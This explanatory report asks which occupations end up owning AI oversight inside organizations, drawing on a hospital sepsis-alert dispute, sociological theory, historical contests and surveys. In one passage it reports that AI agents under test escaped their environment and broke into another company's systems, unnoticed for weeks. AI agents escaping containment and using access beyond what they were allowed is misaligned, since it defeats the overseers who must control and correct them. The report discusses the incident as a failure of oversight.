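# Which occupation ends up owning AI oversight inside organizations

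## What AI oversight at work consists of

AI oversight is the work of approving, monitoring, overriding, halting and investigating artificial intelligence systems inside an organization, and of answering for what they do. In most workplaces, several people of different occupations and ranks share this work, and they don't always know which parts are theirs. Laws and company policies, however, often describe it as the job of a single "human in the loop".

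### A sepsis alert in Henderson

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over an alert involving Adam Hart, a nurse who has worked for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who supervised Hart, followed the protocol and told him to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not handle the usual amount of fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered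 dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

An earlier version, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), has a different ending, in which the patient got a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Both versions appear to rest on Hart's own account. The hospital would not discuss the case, and said only that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes the episode as *Incident 1374* but lists the alert's developer as unknown. The medical merits of the case therefore can't be judged from these sources, but the roles are fairly clear.

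The physician could override the alert, and did so by ordering a different treatment. The charge nurse may have been able to override it too, or at least to call a doctor before insisting. Hart could object and refuse to give the drip himself, but that gained only a few minutes, since the charge nurse could presumably have found another nurse to hang the bag. Neither account mentions anyone present who could halt the system, by stopping the alert from firing for dialysis patients until someone had checked it, or anyone who tried to afterwards.

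Nurses "still carry the risk", as Scientific American puts it. Hart would have had to answer for the result if he had given the fluid and the woman's lungs had filled, or if he had defied the protocol and she had died of sepsis. Whoever chose the alert and tied it to a standing order was elsewhere in the building or had left years before.

### The tasks, and who holds them

This section distinguishes overrides, halts, sign-offs and advisory roles. An override sets aside one output or instruction in one case, while the system keeps running. A halt stops the system, or one use of it, for everyone until someone has checked it. A sign-off is consent the organization must have before a system goes into use, so withholding it blocks the launch. A person in an advisory role can warn and recommend, but the system goes ahead if the listener disagrees. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and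 colleagues (2026) insist that being able to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop does not amount to control. They write mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced models, but also ask who can say no in the hospitals and factories that use them.

Approval can belong to many people at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and any of them can hold the countdown with a "no-go", even if all the others approve.

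*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example in which different people monitor and override the software. The software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A hiring manager can ignore an applicant's score if poor audio garbled the transcript. A technician watches a dashboard of error rates and fairness measures, and can see that scores run low for a whole group of applicants, such as people whose first language isn't English. The manager would probably miss this pattern because they read one file at a time.

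The right to order a halt and the means to carry it out can belong to different organizations. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and restored access in stages by July 1. The organization that investigates an incident can also be different from the one that stops it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

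Answering for harm is the task that organizations seem least sure about. *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, reports on more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and similar fields. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system did serious harm, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer and 13 percent the chief information security officer, while 20 percent did not know. Their jobs are close to the question, so the spread of answers is more telling than it would be in a poll of all employees.

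### Oversight across ranks

Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework after a 2025 research seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They separate the task an AI system helps with from the oversight of that task, and divide the oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers handle individual outputs as they appear. Systemic overseers look at performance over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. These layers are roles, so one person can fill several. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool also oversees it each time she corrects its report.

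Air traffic control is their most detailed example. AI tools there predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast aircraft paths, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and oversees the AI as part of ordinary work, by accepting or rejecting its recommendations. Supervisors monitor several sectors and the controllers' workload, and decide whether a system should be on or off. Safety engineers trace the causes of errors that controllers report, and developers retrain the models. Compliance staff, who are separate from operations under the scheme, can demand evidence and approve or suspend a system.

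Even on paper, the roles of controller and supervisor overlap. In one passage, both may disable a malfunctioning system. In another, controllers may temporarily switch off particular functions when the risk is high, while supervisors decide about the system. Gaube and colleagues themselves list unclear responsibilities between the two roles among the ways oversight could fail. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

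| Setting | Who sets aside one output | Who stops the system or a use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | The radiologist | The clinical lead, for the conditions affected; a governance committee can restrict use to some patients |
| Hiring | The hiring manager | A technician or a compliance officer |
| Air traffic control | The controller | The supervisor; compliance staff can suspend |
| Automated insulin delivery | The patient or a caregiver | The same person, for that patient's own pump |

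These are worked examples by researchers who know the fields, but they can't replace a survey of actual hospitals and control rooms. Still, the pattern fits Henderson. In the first three rows, the person closest to the case is allowed to override, and someone further away, usually of higher rank or in a different department, is allowed to halt. The insulin pump is the exception because its only user is also the only person at risk. The manufacturer is still responsible for fixing a fault common to every pump.

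### What a usable power to halt needs

A single line in a job description can give someone the power to halt a system, but to use it they need information that something is wrong, a formal right to act, the technical means, enough time, and protection from punishment afterwards.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use moral philosophy to reach a similar list. They argue that an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, has self-control (which a dull enough monitoring job can wear away), and wants to do the job properly. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility. They call a control that changes nothing a "pseudo-option". Their two examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. Hart's objection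 was close to the second example until a doctor overheard it.

Oversight requires information to reach someone who can interpret it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Hart had excellent information about one woman but very little about how often the alert misfired on dialysis patients in general, and a case for halting the alert would have required that information.

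Often nobody has the formal right to stop an AI system. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle depended on the type of harm. For deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, it was mostly legal, in that somebody had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, it was mostly technical. This split between missing authority and missing means is more useful than the 80 percent figure, which is not a failure rate for stopping AI because a database of harms will leave out most of the cases that someone caught in time. Perez adds that an organization also has to settle whose knowledge counts as grounds for a stop, which bears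 directly on rank.

ISACA's figures suggest that many organizations are weak on the technical means of oversight. In the March preview, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 percent believed it would take an hour at most, and 7 percent said longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* puts the share with a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI at 12 percent. Some respondents who didn't know may have colleagues who do, so the poll is a better measure of awareness than of the ability to halt a system. But having to find out during an incident whether a system can be shut down delays the response. The technical means also include a backup. Many air traffic organizations keep a basic system that does just enough for every aircraft to land, because switching off the main system without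 one would be dangerous.

The time available for an oversight decision depends partly on design. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while a supervisor thinks, and the hiring manager may have hundreds of interviews and a deadline. Stock exchanges set in advance the price movement that stops trading, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

Oversight also depends on whether workers can be punished for intervening. Any worker on a Toyota production line may pull the "andon cord" to stop the line, and nobody may penalize the worker for it. Nurses have weaker protection. The Nevada Revised Statutes forbid medical facilities to retaliate against them for certain refusals. One ground is that the nurse lacks the knowledge, skill or experience for the task, which hardly applied to Hart, who had the skill but thought the order was wrong. Another is an objection made under a written policy,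 which *NRS 449.2423* requires certain facilities in larger counties to adopt, and that protection would depend largely on the policy's wording. Such protections let a nurse refuse a task but not switch off the alert that produced it. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has been campaigning for protection from discipline when nurses disregard automated advice, which suggests that its members don't assume they already have it.

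Overseers left with the blame but not the power may also stop thinking of the outcome as theirs. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had such a choice. This finding is about how overseers feel, and is little evidence of whom an employer would discipline.

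Even all five conditions together don't guarantee a stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. In the surveillance video, as Perez describes it, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and a couple of them pulled at him, but none pressed the marked stop button, which anybody was entitled to press. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later.

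### The occupations that could do this work

An occupation is a recognized kind of paid work, such as nursing or bookkeeping. A profession is an occupation whose members have convinced others that the work takes special training, and who usually have a say, often through licensing, in who may do it. Status is the standing of one occupation or rank relative to another, and it affects whose objections people heed. Hart and the physician both thought the standard dose of fluid was wrong for this patient, but the same opinion sounded like defiance when it came from Hart and was a treatment decision when it came from the physician.

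The sociologist Andrew Abbott called an occupation's recognized control over a kind of work its jurisdiction. Nobody has settled jurisdiction over AI oversight yet, and these are the main candidates:

- Privacy staff already assess new uses of personal data, which many AI systems depend on.
- Lawyers interpret the statutes and the vendor contracts, and mostly advise.
- Security staff respond to intrusions at any hour and can often cut a system off from the network.
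- Risk managers keep track of what could go wrong and help set how much exposure the organization accepts.
- Compliance officers check that the organization follows its legal duties and its own rules.
- Internal auditors test other people's controls, and stay out of running them to remain independent.
- Engineers and data scientists build or maintain the systems, and tend to have their hands nearest the actual switch.
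- Clinicians, like controllers and other front-line experts, meet the individual case and are often the first to notice an error in it.
- Chief AI officers are executives with a formal remit over an organization's AI, often on top of another post.

Some of them are already earning qualifications in AI oversight. By March 2026 ISACA was advertising three credentials, in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk.

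## How occupations win control of new work

ISACA's three credentials in AI audit, security and risk are an early move in a kind of contest that sociologists have studied for decades. The best-known account is Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier sociologists had mostly studied professions one at a time, asking how each acquired its association, exams and code of ethics. Abbott started with the work and the occupations competing for it. If one occupation controls a task, its neighbours don't, so explaining the rise of one requires looking at the others.

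### Abbott's theory, step by step

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis means gathering the facts of a problem and assigning it to a category the occupation recognizes. Treatment means prescribing a remedy. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection isn't obvious. For the sepsis alert in Henderson, someone would have to find out whether it misfires on dialysis patients in general or misled one charge nurse (diagnosis). They would then weigh the patients it harms against those it catches in time (inference), and change the alert, retrain the staff or leave things alone (treatment).

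An occupation's security depends a good deal on how much inference its work requires. If workers can match problems to remedies by rote, an employer can give the work to cheaper people or to a machine. But an occupation that has to reason through every case from scratch will struggle to show that it solves them well.

Many occupations have skill, but professions also have a body of abstract knowledge, which universities usually maintain and from which the practical techniques derive. Professions use this knowledge to train recruits and impress outsiders, but its main use in a contest is to redescribe somebody else's problem as their own. Problems in AI oversight are easy to redescribe. A biased hiring model is a misuse of personal data to privacy staff, an operational risk to a risk manager, a failed control to an auditor and a future lawsuit to a lawyer. They can all be right, so the facts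 alone won't decide who gets the work. Knowledge can also be too abstract, though. *The system of professions*, a later review of the book for an audience of librarians, describes the contest as being over "solvable problems", so an occupation that can describe the fault in an AI system but has no remedy for it has a weak claim.

Occupations claim control of work through the law, public opinion and the workplace. Legislatures and courts can grant exclusive rights, such as the right to prescribe a drug, which are precise and slow to change. Public opinion is vaguer and mostly determines which kind of expert people think of first. In the workplace, a claim depends on who actually does the job, and the boundaries between occupations blur because busy people cover for each other and subordinates learn much of their superiors' work. For example, an experienced intensive-care nurse may know more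 about a drug than the new doctor who prescribes it.

Occupations compete for work when something disturbs the existing division of tasks. A technology or a law may create tasks that no occupation holds, or an occupation may drop old tasks for better ones. Neighbouring occupations then move to take on the unclaimed work. Whichever one gets it may give up some of its other work, leaving that open to others in turn. For example, a privacy team that spends its days reviewing AI systems has less time for people who want copies of their own data, and that work may pass to paralegals or to software.

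Abbott lists six settlements in which a contest can come to rest. Here is how each would look in AI oversight:

| Settlement | What it means | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One occupation holds the work and keeps others out | Only the chief AI officer's staff may approve, halt or investigate a system |
| Subordination | One occupation directs another that does part of the work | Nurses check a system's outputs under rules that doctors write |
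| Divided labour | Each occupation holds its own part of the work | Clinicians override single outputs, engineers halt the system, and lawyers sign off the contract |
| Advisory control | One occupation may interpret or criticize what another does in its own field | An ethics team can object to a launch that the product managers control |
| Intellectual control | One occupation keeps the underlying knowledge while others practise | Computer scientists design the tests that everybody else runs |
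| Division by client | Occupations do similar work for different clients | Risk specialists oversee AI at banks, and IT contractors do it for small firms |

Real arrangements often mix several of these. Some of the 2026 work on AI oversight fits the scheme fairly well. Gaube and colleagues in effect propose divided labour among real-time, systemic and compliance overseers. Perez asks whose knowledge counts as grounds for a stop, which is Abbott's question about jurisdiction applied to a single decision.

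Four earlier contests are a reasonable test of the theory. They all took place inside large organizations, after a law, a technology or a reorganization opened some work to competition between occupations.

### Personnel managers and a vague law

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers to guess how to comply. In *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), the sociologist Frank Dobbin used historical records and surveys of employers to show that mainly personnel managers worked out the answer. They told executives that courts would want to see measures such as written job descriptions, open posting of vacancies and formal evaluations, many of which personnel departments already knew how to run. Executives agreed, and judges and regulators later accepted much of this as evidence of good faith. Lawyers had the better formal claim to interpret a statute,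 but personnel managers offered specific practices before anyone knew what the law required.

Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, gave a similar but more critical account. In *Working Law* (2016) and earlier papers, she argued that employers responded to an ambiguous law by creating visible structures, such as policies and equal-opportunity offices, and that judges came to treat these structures as compliance, whether or not they changed who got hired. With Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger, she also found that personnel and legal journals had exaggerated the threat of wrongful-dismissal suits. The exaggeration made the services of the journals' writers and readers more valuable.

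Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested whether the work that personnel managers had won helped the people it was meant to help. They matched federal workforce reports from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each had adopted which diversity programme. They compared each workplace before and after adoption, controlling for national trends, size, industry employment and many other factors. The outcome was the odds that a manager belonged to a given group.

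| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

The programmes in the top three rows make somebody responsible for the result, while those in the bottom two try to change how managers think. The figures are changes in odds, and the starting points were low. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 percent of managers to an estimated 1.8 percent. Some of the weaker programmes also did better where somebody was responsible. Training, for instance, was associated with more white women in management only in workplaces that had a plan,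 a committee or dedicated staff.

Employers chose when to adopt these programmes, and a firm might appoint diversity staff in the same year that it began promoting more women for other reasons. Kalev and colleagues tested for this in several ways and got much the same results, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Dobbin and Kalev also offer a plausible mechanism. They concluded from interviews with managers that a diversity manager or task force creates "evaluation apprehension", in which people who make hiring decisions expect someone to review their choices. The evidence for training has not improved since. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a review and a large field experiment in which anti-bias training had little or no effect on behaviour.

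The comparison between committees and full-time staff is the most relevant to the contest over AI oversight. Committees drawn from several departments did at least as well as dedicated specialists for women, and about as well for black men. That is good evidence for naming someone responsible, but weak evidence for giving the work to any particular occupation. It also doesn't show the effect of a power to block. The federal order that prompted many of these appointments directed contractors to pick someone with "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management", but the survey recorded only whether a post existed, not what its holder could stop. In earlier work that Kalev and colleagues cite, Edelman and Stephen Petterson had found that equal-opportunity departments raised diversity only indirectly, by expanding recruitment programmes.

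### Chief privacy officers

Privacy followed a similar course a generation later. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011), the first study in fifteen years of how corporations managed privacy, draws on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. American privacy law looked weak and patchy on paper, yet these officers had influence. They traced much of it to the Federal Trade Commission, which could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without saying in advance what these were. Companies therefore needed someone to anticipate the objections of regulators and customers early enough for engineers to change the product.

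Bamberger and Mulligan then interviewed regulators, privacy officers and engineers at the privacy officers' firms, covering the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK, as they told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. According to the summary of the resulting book, *Privacy on the Ground*, firms in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended toward compliance processes and away from privacy practices embedded in the business. This fits Abbott's point about inference. A detailed law guarantees that somebody has the job, but if it also specifies every form, the job needs little judgment and gets little influence. The European rules have since changed and now give many data protection officers a protected position.

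People whose colleagues regard them as leaders have probably been successful, and they were describing their own success. The thesis has also been welcome in the privacy profession. In *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, a recording from the profession's own association, the IAPP, Mulligan tells the audience that earlier debates had "missed the crucial role of the privacy professional".

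Waldman (2018) studied the engineers and other technologists who design products and found that they had a much thinner notion of privacy, which barely affected design. Chief privacy officers may set policy at the top, but Waldman argues that privacy has to be a priority for the people doing the design work. Both accounts can be true of the same company. Privacy officers won the right to write the policy and to be consulted, but in many firms the engineers kept control of the product. The settlement there was a division of labour on the organization chart, but in practice it was often closer to advisory control.

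### Laboratory safety staff who took out the waste

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) is the clearest comparison of the four. Huising followed two groups of safety specialists at a large American university for two years. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological materials such as viruses and toxins. Seventy-one laboratories used both kinds of material, so the same scientists dealt with both groups. The two groups had similar qualifications, legal mandates and control over the licences a laboratory needed to start work.

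The health physicists did everything connected with radiation, including delivering supplies, wiping floors to test for contamination and removing waste, so they were in each laboratory two or three times a month. The biosafety officers did only the work that needed their expertise. They read research protocols and journals, ran training and inspected once a year, but left the waste to contractors. They hoped that scientists would see them as peers. The health physicists did not expect this, since one faculty member had introduced a colleague of theirs to a laboratory as someone who would "tell you about some bullshit".

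In 1999 federal inspectors found that nobody at the university could explain how it kept its laboratories compliant. The university hired managers to standardize compliance work and move much of it to the academic departments. These managers had formal authority over the biosafety officers and health physicists but lacked their expertise, and researchers' complaints gave the managers an opportunity to intervene. Huising recorded 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 of which reached managers, and seven about the health physicists, none of which did.

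For example, both groups required laboratories to keep their doors shut, which researchers hated when their hands were full. When researchers complained to the health physicists, the physicists sympathized, repeated the rule and came back the next day to check that the door was closed. Complaints about the biosafety officers went to the departments' coordinators, who asked which law required closed doors. No law did; the rule rested on the officers' professional judgment. The university dropped the biosafety officers' rule, while the health physicists' rule stayed in place.

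Managers also made the biosafety officers write down how they reached their decisions, which let departments oversee much of the work without them. Managers moved the disposal of contaminated needles and glass to the health physicists, who got extra staff and money in return. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, written by a biosafety officer in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the occupation should be standardized and formalized because so much of its knowledge is tacit and hard to pass on. That may well be good for public safety, but the officers at Huising's university lost control of their knowledge by codifying it.

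Huising distinguishes formal authority, the right to give an order, from the ability to get people to obey it. Both groups had the right, but only the health physicists had much of the ability, which they gained by doing menial work. Expertise was about equal, so it can't explain the result, which is a problem for Abbott. However, Huising studied only one university, and the health physicists' committee was registered with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, which could have made researchers more cautious about challenging them, though Huising considers the two groups' mandates equivalent.

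A committee that reviews AI systems once a year from submitted forms is in a similar position to the biosafety officers, while the engineer everyone calls when the system breaks is closer to the health physicists.

### Dutch intelligence officers and a crime map

The last contest is over an AI system, a learning algorithm that the Dutch police built to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes would happen. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork with the force. The data scientists who built the system worked in a different building, and the police managers who were supposed to use its predictions to send out patrols never really looked at the map it produced. After a trial, evaluators recommended that intelligence officers act as intermediaries between the two groups. These officers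 were back-office staff who searched databases for colleagues, and nobody had thought of them as important.

At first the officers copied out every prediction. The managers found the lists too long and wanted to know the causes, so the officers asked the data scientists why a particular square on the map had turned red. They received a list of variables that didn't show which ones had mattered. When one officer pointed out that the system was predicting car break-ins in places where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist replied that it really was a parking area.

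The officers gave up on understanding the algorithm and turned to the police's own records. They cut the average list from 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, dropped predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as bad locks or known suspects. The managers liked this and gave them twenty minutes at the start of management meetings. In the end the officers largely stopped using the predictions. They worked from their own simpler spreadsheet tool and showed the managers a single slide of advice, without saying where it came from. The managers usually followed the advice and did not notice the change.

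Low-status officers were in effect overriding nearly everything the system produced, with no formal right to do so, while the system kept running and its owners thought the police were using it. The officers won control because someone had to interpret the system's red squares to decide on patrols, and no one else wanted to. The data scientists thought this work was less worthy than the mathematics, and the managers didn't want to hear about it. Abstract knowledge had little to do with the officers' success, since their influence grew while their understanding of the algorithm hardly improved.

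It is unclear whether this made anyone safer, because nobody compared the officers' advice with the predictions it replaced. The station won an award for a 47 percent fall in burglaries, but the fall came while the officers were still interpreting the system's output, and burglars may have moved on to other crimes. If a patrol had gone badly wrong, an investigator would have looked first at the algorithm, even though it had contributed very little.

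### What a licence changes

None of the winners above owed their success to a state licence. The health physicists could earn certification from a private board, as auditors can from ISACA, but so could the biosafety officers who lost. A certificate shows an employer that the holder has passed an exam. A statutory licence legally reserves certain work or a title for its holders, and a regulator outside the firm can end the career of anyone who does the work badly.

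A licence gives professionals a duty that does not come from their employer. A doctor or an engineer who is told to approve something unsafe has a personal duty to refuse. If they approve it and harm follows, they will have to justify the decision to other experts in the field, and their manager's insistence will be a poor defence. They may still be fired for refusing, but they can argue that agreeing could bar them from every later job in the profession, an argument that an ordinary employee lacks. The employer will also find it harder to get the approval from someone else, since anyone else it asks could lose their licence too.

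Hart had a right to refuse as a licensed nurse, but a licence-holder can block a system only if the law requires their signature before it can run. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, by NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, proposes such a requirement. An "AI Architect" would check a system's data and features, certify the model before it goes into use and vouch for the explanations that people receive of its decisions. The architect's professional duties would take precedence over the employer's wishes, and dismissal for carrying them out could count as wrongful. The architect would also be personally liable, carry insurance and face being struck off for misconduct.

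They compare the role to a company's in-house solicitor, who works for one client but must put the public interest first when the two conflict. To support their case that AI belongs among the licensed fields, they reviewed Ireland's 229 regulated professions and found 69 that must carry professional indemnity insurance, all in areas that affect health, safety or rights. The list includes auctioneers and letting agents as well as surgeons, which weakens the evidence that countries license work because it is dangerous.

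The larger difficulty is deciding which work to reserve. Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title of software engineer. But as NiFhaolain and colleagues acknowledge, the engineering regulators' national body has found the practice hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Medicine could reserve acts such as surgery and prescribing, but AI oversight includes a recruiter deciding to ignore a score, and no legislature is likely to make that a crime for the unlicensed. Legislatures are more likely to require a licensed practitioner's signature on a narrow class of systems, which would leave most of the daily work open to everyone else.

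### Objections to the theory

Abbott's critics have often argued that professions matter less than the organizations that employ or hire them. If most professionals are employees, a manager can reassign their work by redrawing the organization chart, as happened to the biosafety officers. Lawyers have one of the strongest licences of any occupation, yet *The Legal Profession*, a study of the Chicago bar, concluded that clients' interests shaped the profession's structure more than forces within it did. *Understanding professionals and their workplaces*, by Brock, Leblebici and Muzio, describes how research on professional organizations grew during the second half of the twentieth century, with autonomy and external control among its main themes.

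Abbott's defenders can answer that his theory always included the workplace as one of its three audiences, and that an employer needs someone to define a task before assigning it. American executives could decide who handled equal opportunity, but they relied on personnel managers' description of the problem. Employers also have less control over daily work than they appear to have on an organization chart. *Co-opting regulation*, a seventeen-month ethnography of a bioscience laboratory, found that scientists used their own judgment to combine safety rules with their expert practices, so compliance depended on their willingness. The Dutch police managers were in charge throughout but did not understand the work they were managing.

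For AI oversight, the critics are probably right about titles and budgets. Most of the candidate occupations have no licence, and their members can't easily set up on their own if their employer gives the work to someone else. The professions will mostly have influence indirectly, by shaping what executives believe the job involves.

Another criticism is that Abbott overstates the importance of abstract knowledge. In the university laboratories, two safety groups with equal expertise had opposite outcomes, and in the Dutch police, the people who understood the algorithm best lost control of how the police used it. Huising quotes the sociologist Gil Eyal's view that organizations value "sheer capacity to accomplish this task better or faster". Knowledge still seems to matter for getting a mandate. Neither safety group would have been in the laboratories without its scientific and legal training,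 but that training did much less to help them keep the work.

The theory also assumes that occupations want more work, which is doubtful when the work comes with blame. Professionals have long "hived off" tasks that might lower their standing, and Huising's biosafety officers did so even when the tasks would have helped them. AI oversight involves a lot of dull monitoring and a good chance of being blamed when something goes wrong. Abbott's concept of subordination, in which a senior occupation keeps the decisions and passes the checking down, can explain part of this. But some vacancies may stay open because nobody wants them, or go to whoever is least able to refuse them.

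### Five predictions

Amended by the four cases, the theory gives the following expectations for AI oversight:

1. Most large organizations will settle on divided labour. No single occupation will hold approval, monitoring, halting and investigation together, and where a chief AI officer formally does, other departments will go on making many of the decisions. A licensed AI profession with exclusive rights over all of this work would show the prediction to be wrong.

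2. Where the rules are vague, the first occupation to arrive with a ready-made procedure will define what compliance means. That favours privacy staff with their impact assessments, risk managers with their registers and auditors with their control tests, even for AI faults that these tools fit badly. More detailed rules will make these posts more secure and possibly less influential.

3. Overseers who mainly review documents will lose tasks to people who deal with the system's everyday faults. The sign to look for is users' complaints about the reviewers reaching senior management, followed by a demand that the reviewers write their judgment down as a checklist.

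4. Where users can't tell why a system produces its outputs, the people who explain them will acquire a power to override that nobody formally gave them. Some will quietly replace the outputs with their own judgment, so official figures for how far an organization relies on its AI will be too high.

5. Licensed staff will have the firmest grounds for refusing, but mostly in single cases. Unless a law requires their signature, halting a system for everyone will depend on an executive's backing, whatever the job description says.

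## Which occupations are doing AI oversight now

Most organizations that have assigned AI oversight have added it to the work of an existing department, usually privacy, legal or IT. No occupation leads it in close to a majority of them, which fits the expectation that the work will be divided. The evidence comes mainly from surveys about "AI governance", a term that covers policies, risk assessments and committees but hardly includes overriding single outputs. Adam Hart was overseeing AI when he refused to follow the sepsis alert, but these surveys would probably miss a nurse like him.

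### Who leads and who helps

IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* has the most detailed breakdown. The privacy association produced it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories answered the survey in spring 2024, a year before publication. They reported which function had "primary responsibility for AI governance". According to IAPP's one-page summary, a second question asked, "Which organizational functions have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance?"

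| Function | Primary responsibility | Has or will have additional responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% |
| IT | 17% | 52% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |

Security staff rarely lead, but they help about as often as lawyers do. Risk management led in another 4 percent of organizations, and human resources in none. Respondents expected their organizations to need about ten people each for AI governance over the following year, but only 8 percent of organizations were recruiting specialists, so most of the new overseers were going to be current employees who already had other duties.

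Two much higher figures for privacy are in circulation. The first appeared in May 2026 in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, an interview with Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI governance centre. According to the introduction, 67 percent of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. AdExchanger probably misread the IAPP's summary, in which 67 percent is the share of respondents confident of complying with the EU's AI Act "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". AdExchanger doesn't name the survey, so the figure could come from a newer one, but privacy's share would then have tripled in about two years.

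The second figure is that 68 percent of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* attributes it to the IAPP's latest salary survey. That survey, published as *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), collected answers from more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025, at least 77 percent of whom held an IAPP certificate. The 68 percent measures how many privacy professionals have some AI duties, so it doesn't show how many firms have put privacy in charge.

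The 68 percent figure is hard to interpret even as a share of people. Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a software vendor's summary, reports that only 36 percent of the 1,600 respondents had AI duties and that 98 percent of those also had privacy duties, which makes about 560 people with both. If they were 68 percent of the privacy professionals, only about 830 respondents would work in privacy, which is surprisingly few for a survey by a privacy association. The 68 percent may have a narrower base. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, which the vendor also names as the source, asked "Has your privacy function acquired additional responsibility?", and 80 percent said yes. If the 68 percent refers only to them, the share of all privacy professionals falls to 54 percent.

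### Privacy staff

Privacy staff say they know how to judge whether an organization should use personal information for a given purpose, and how to document the answer. Troester-Falk, a privacy consultant, argues that they were reviewing systems for fairness, harm and means of redress long before anyone called it AI governance. The IAPP supports the claim with its AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. The IAPP's official textbook for the certificate, *AI Governance*, covers governance structures, risk management and regulation. As with ISACA's certificates, no work is restricted to AIGP holders.

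Their main task is the impact assessment, a questionnaire and review that a project must go through before launch. IBM first built its tool for privacy assessments under the EU's data protection law, then added questions about AI and renamed its Chief Privacy Office the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Mastercard, a team that grew out of the privacy and data strategy functions screens AI projects. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer.

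At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and brought in IT. The programme moved further from IT after a chief technology officer left. IAPP, a privacy association, concludes from this case that the department that first raised the issue with senior management ended up responsible for it. Personnel managers became responsible for equal-opportunity work in much the same way, by offering a procedure early. IAPP published the AI cases with its software partner, so they are better evidence of how privacy departments get oversight work than of how often they do.

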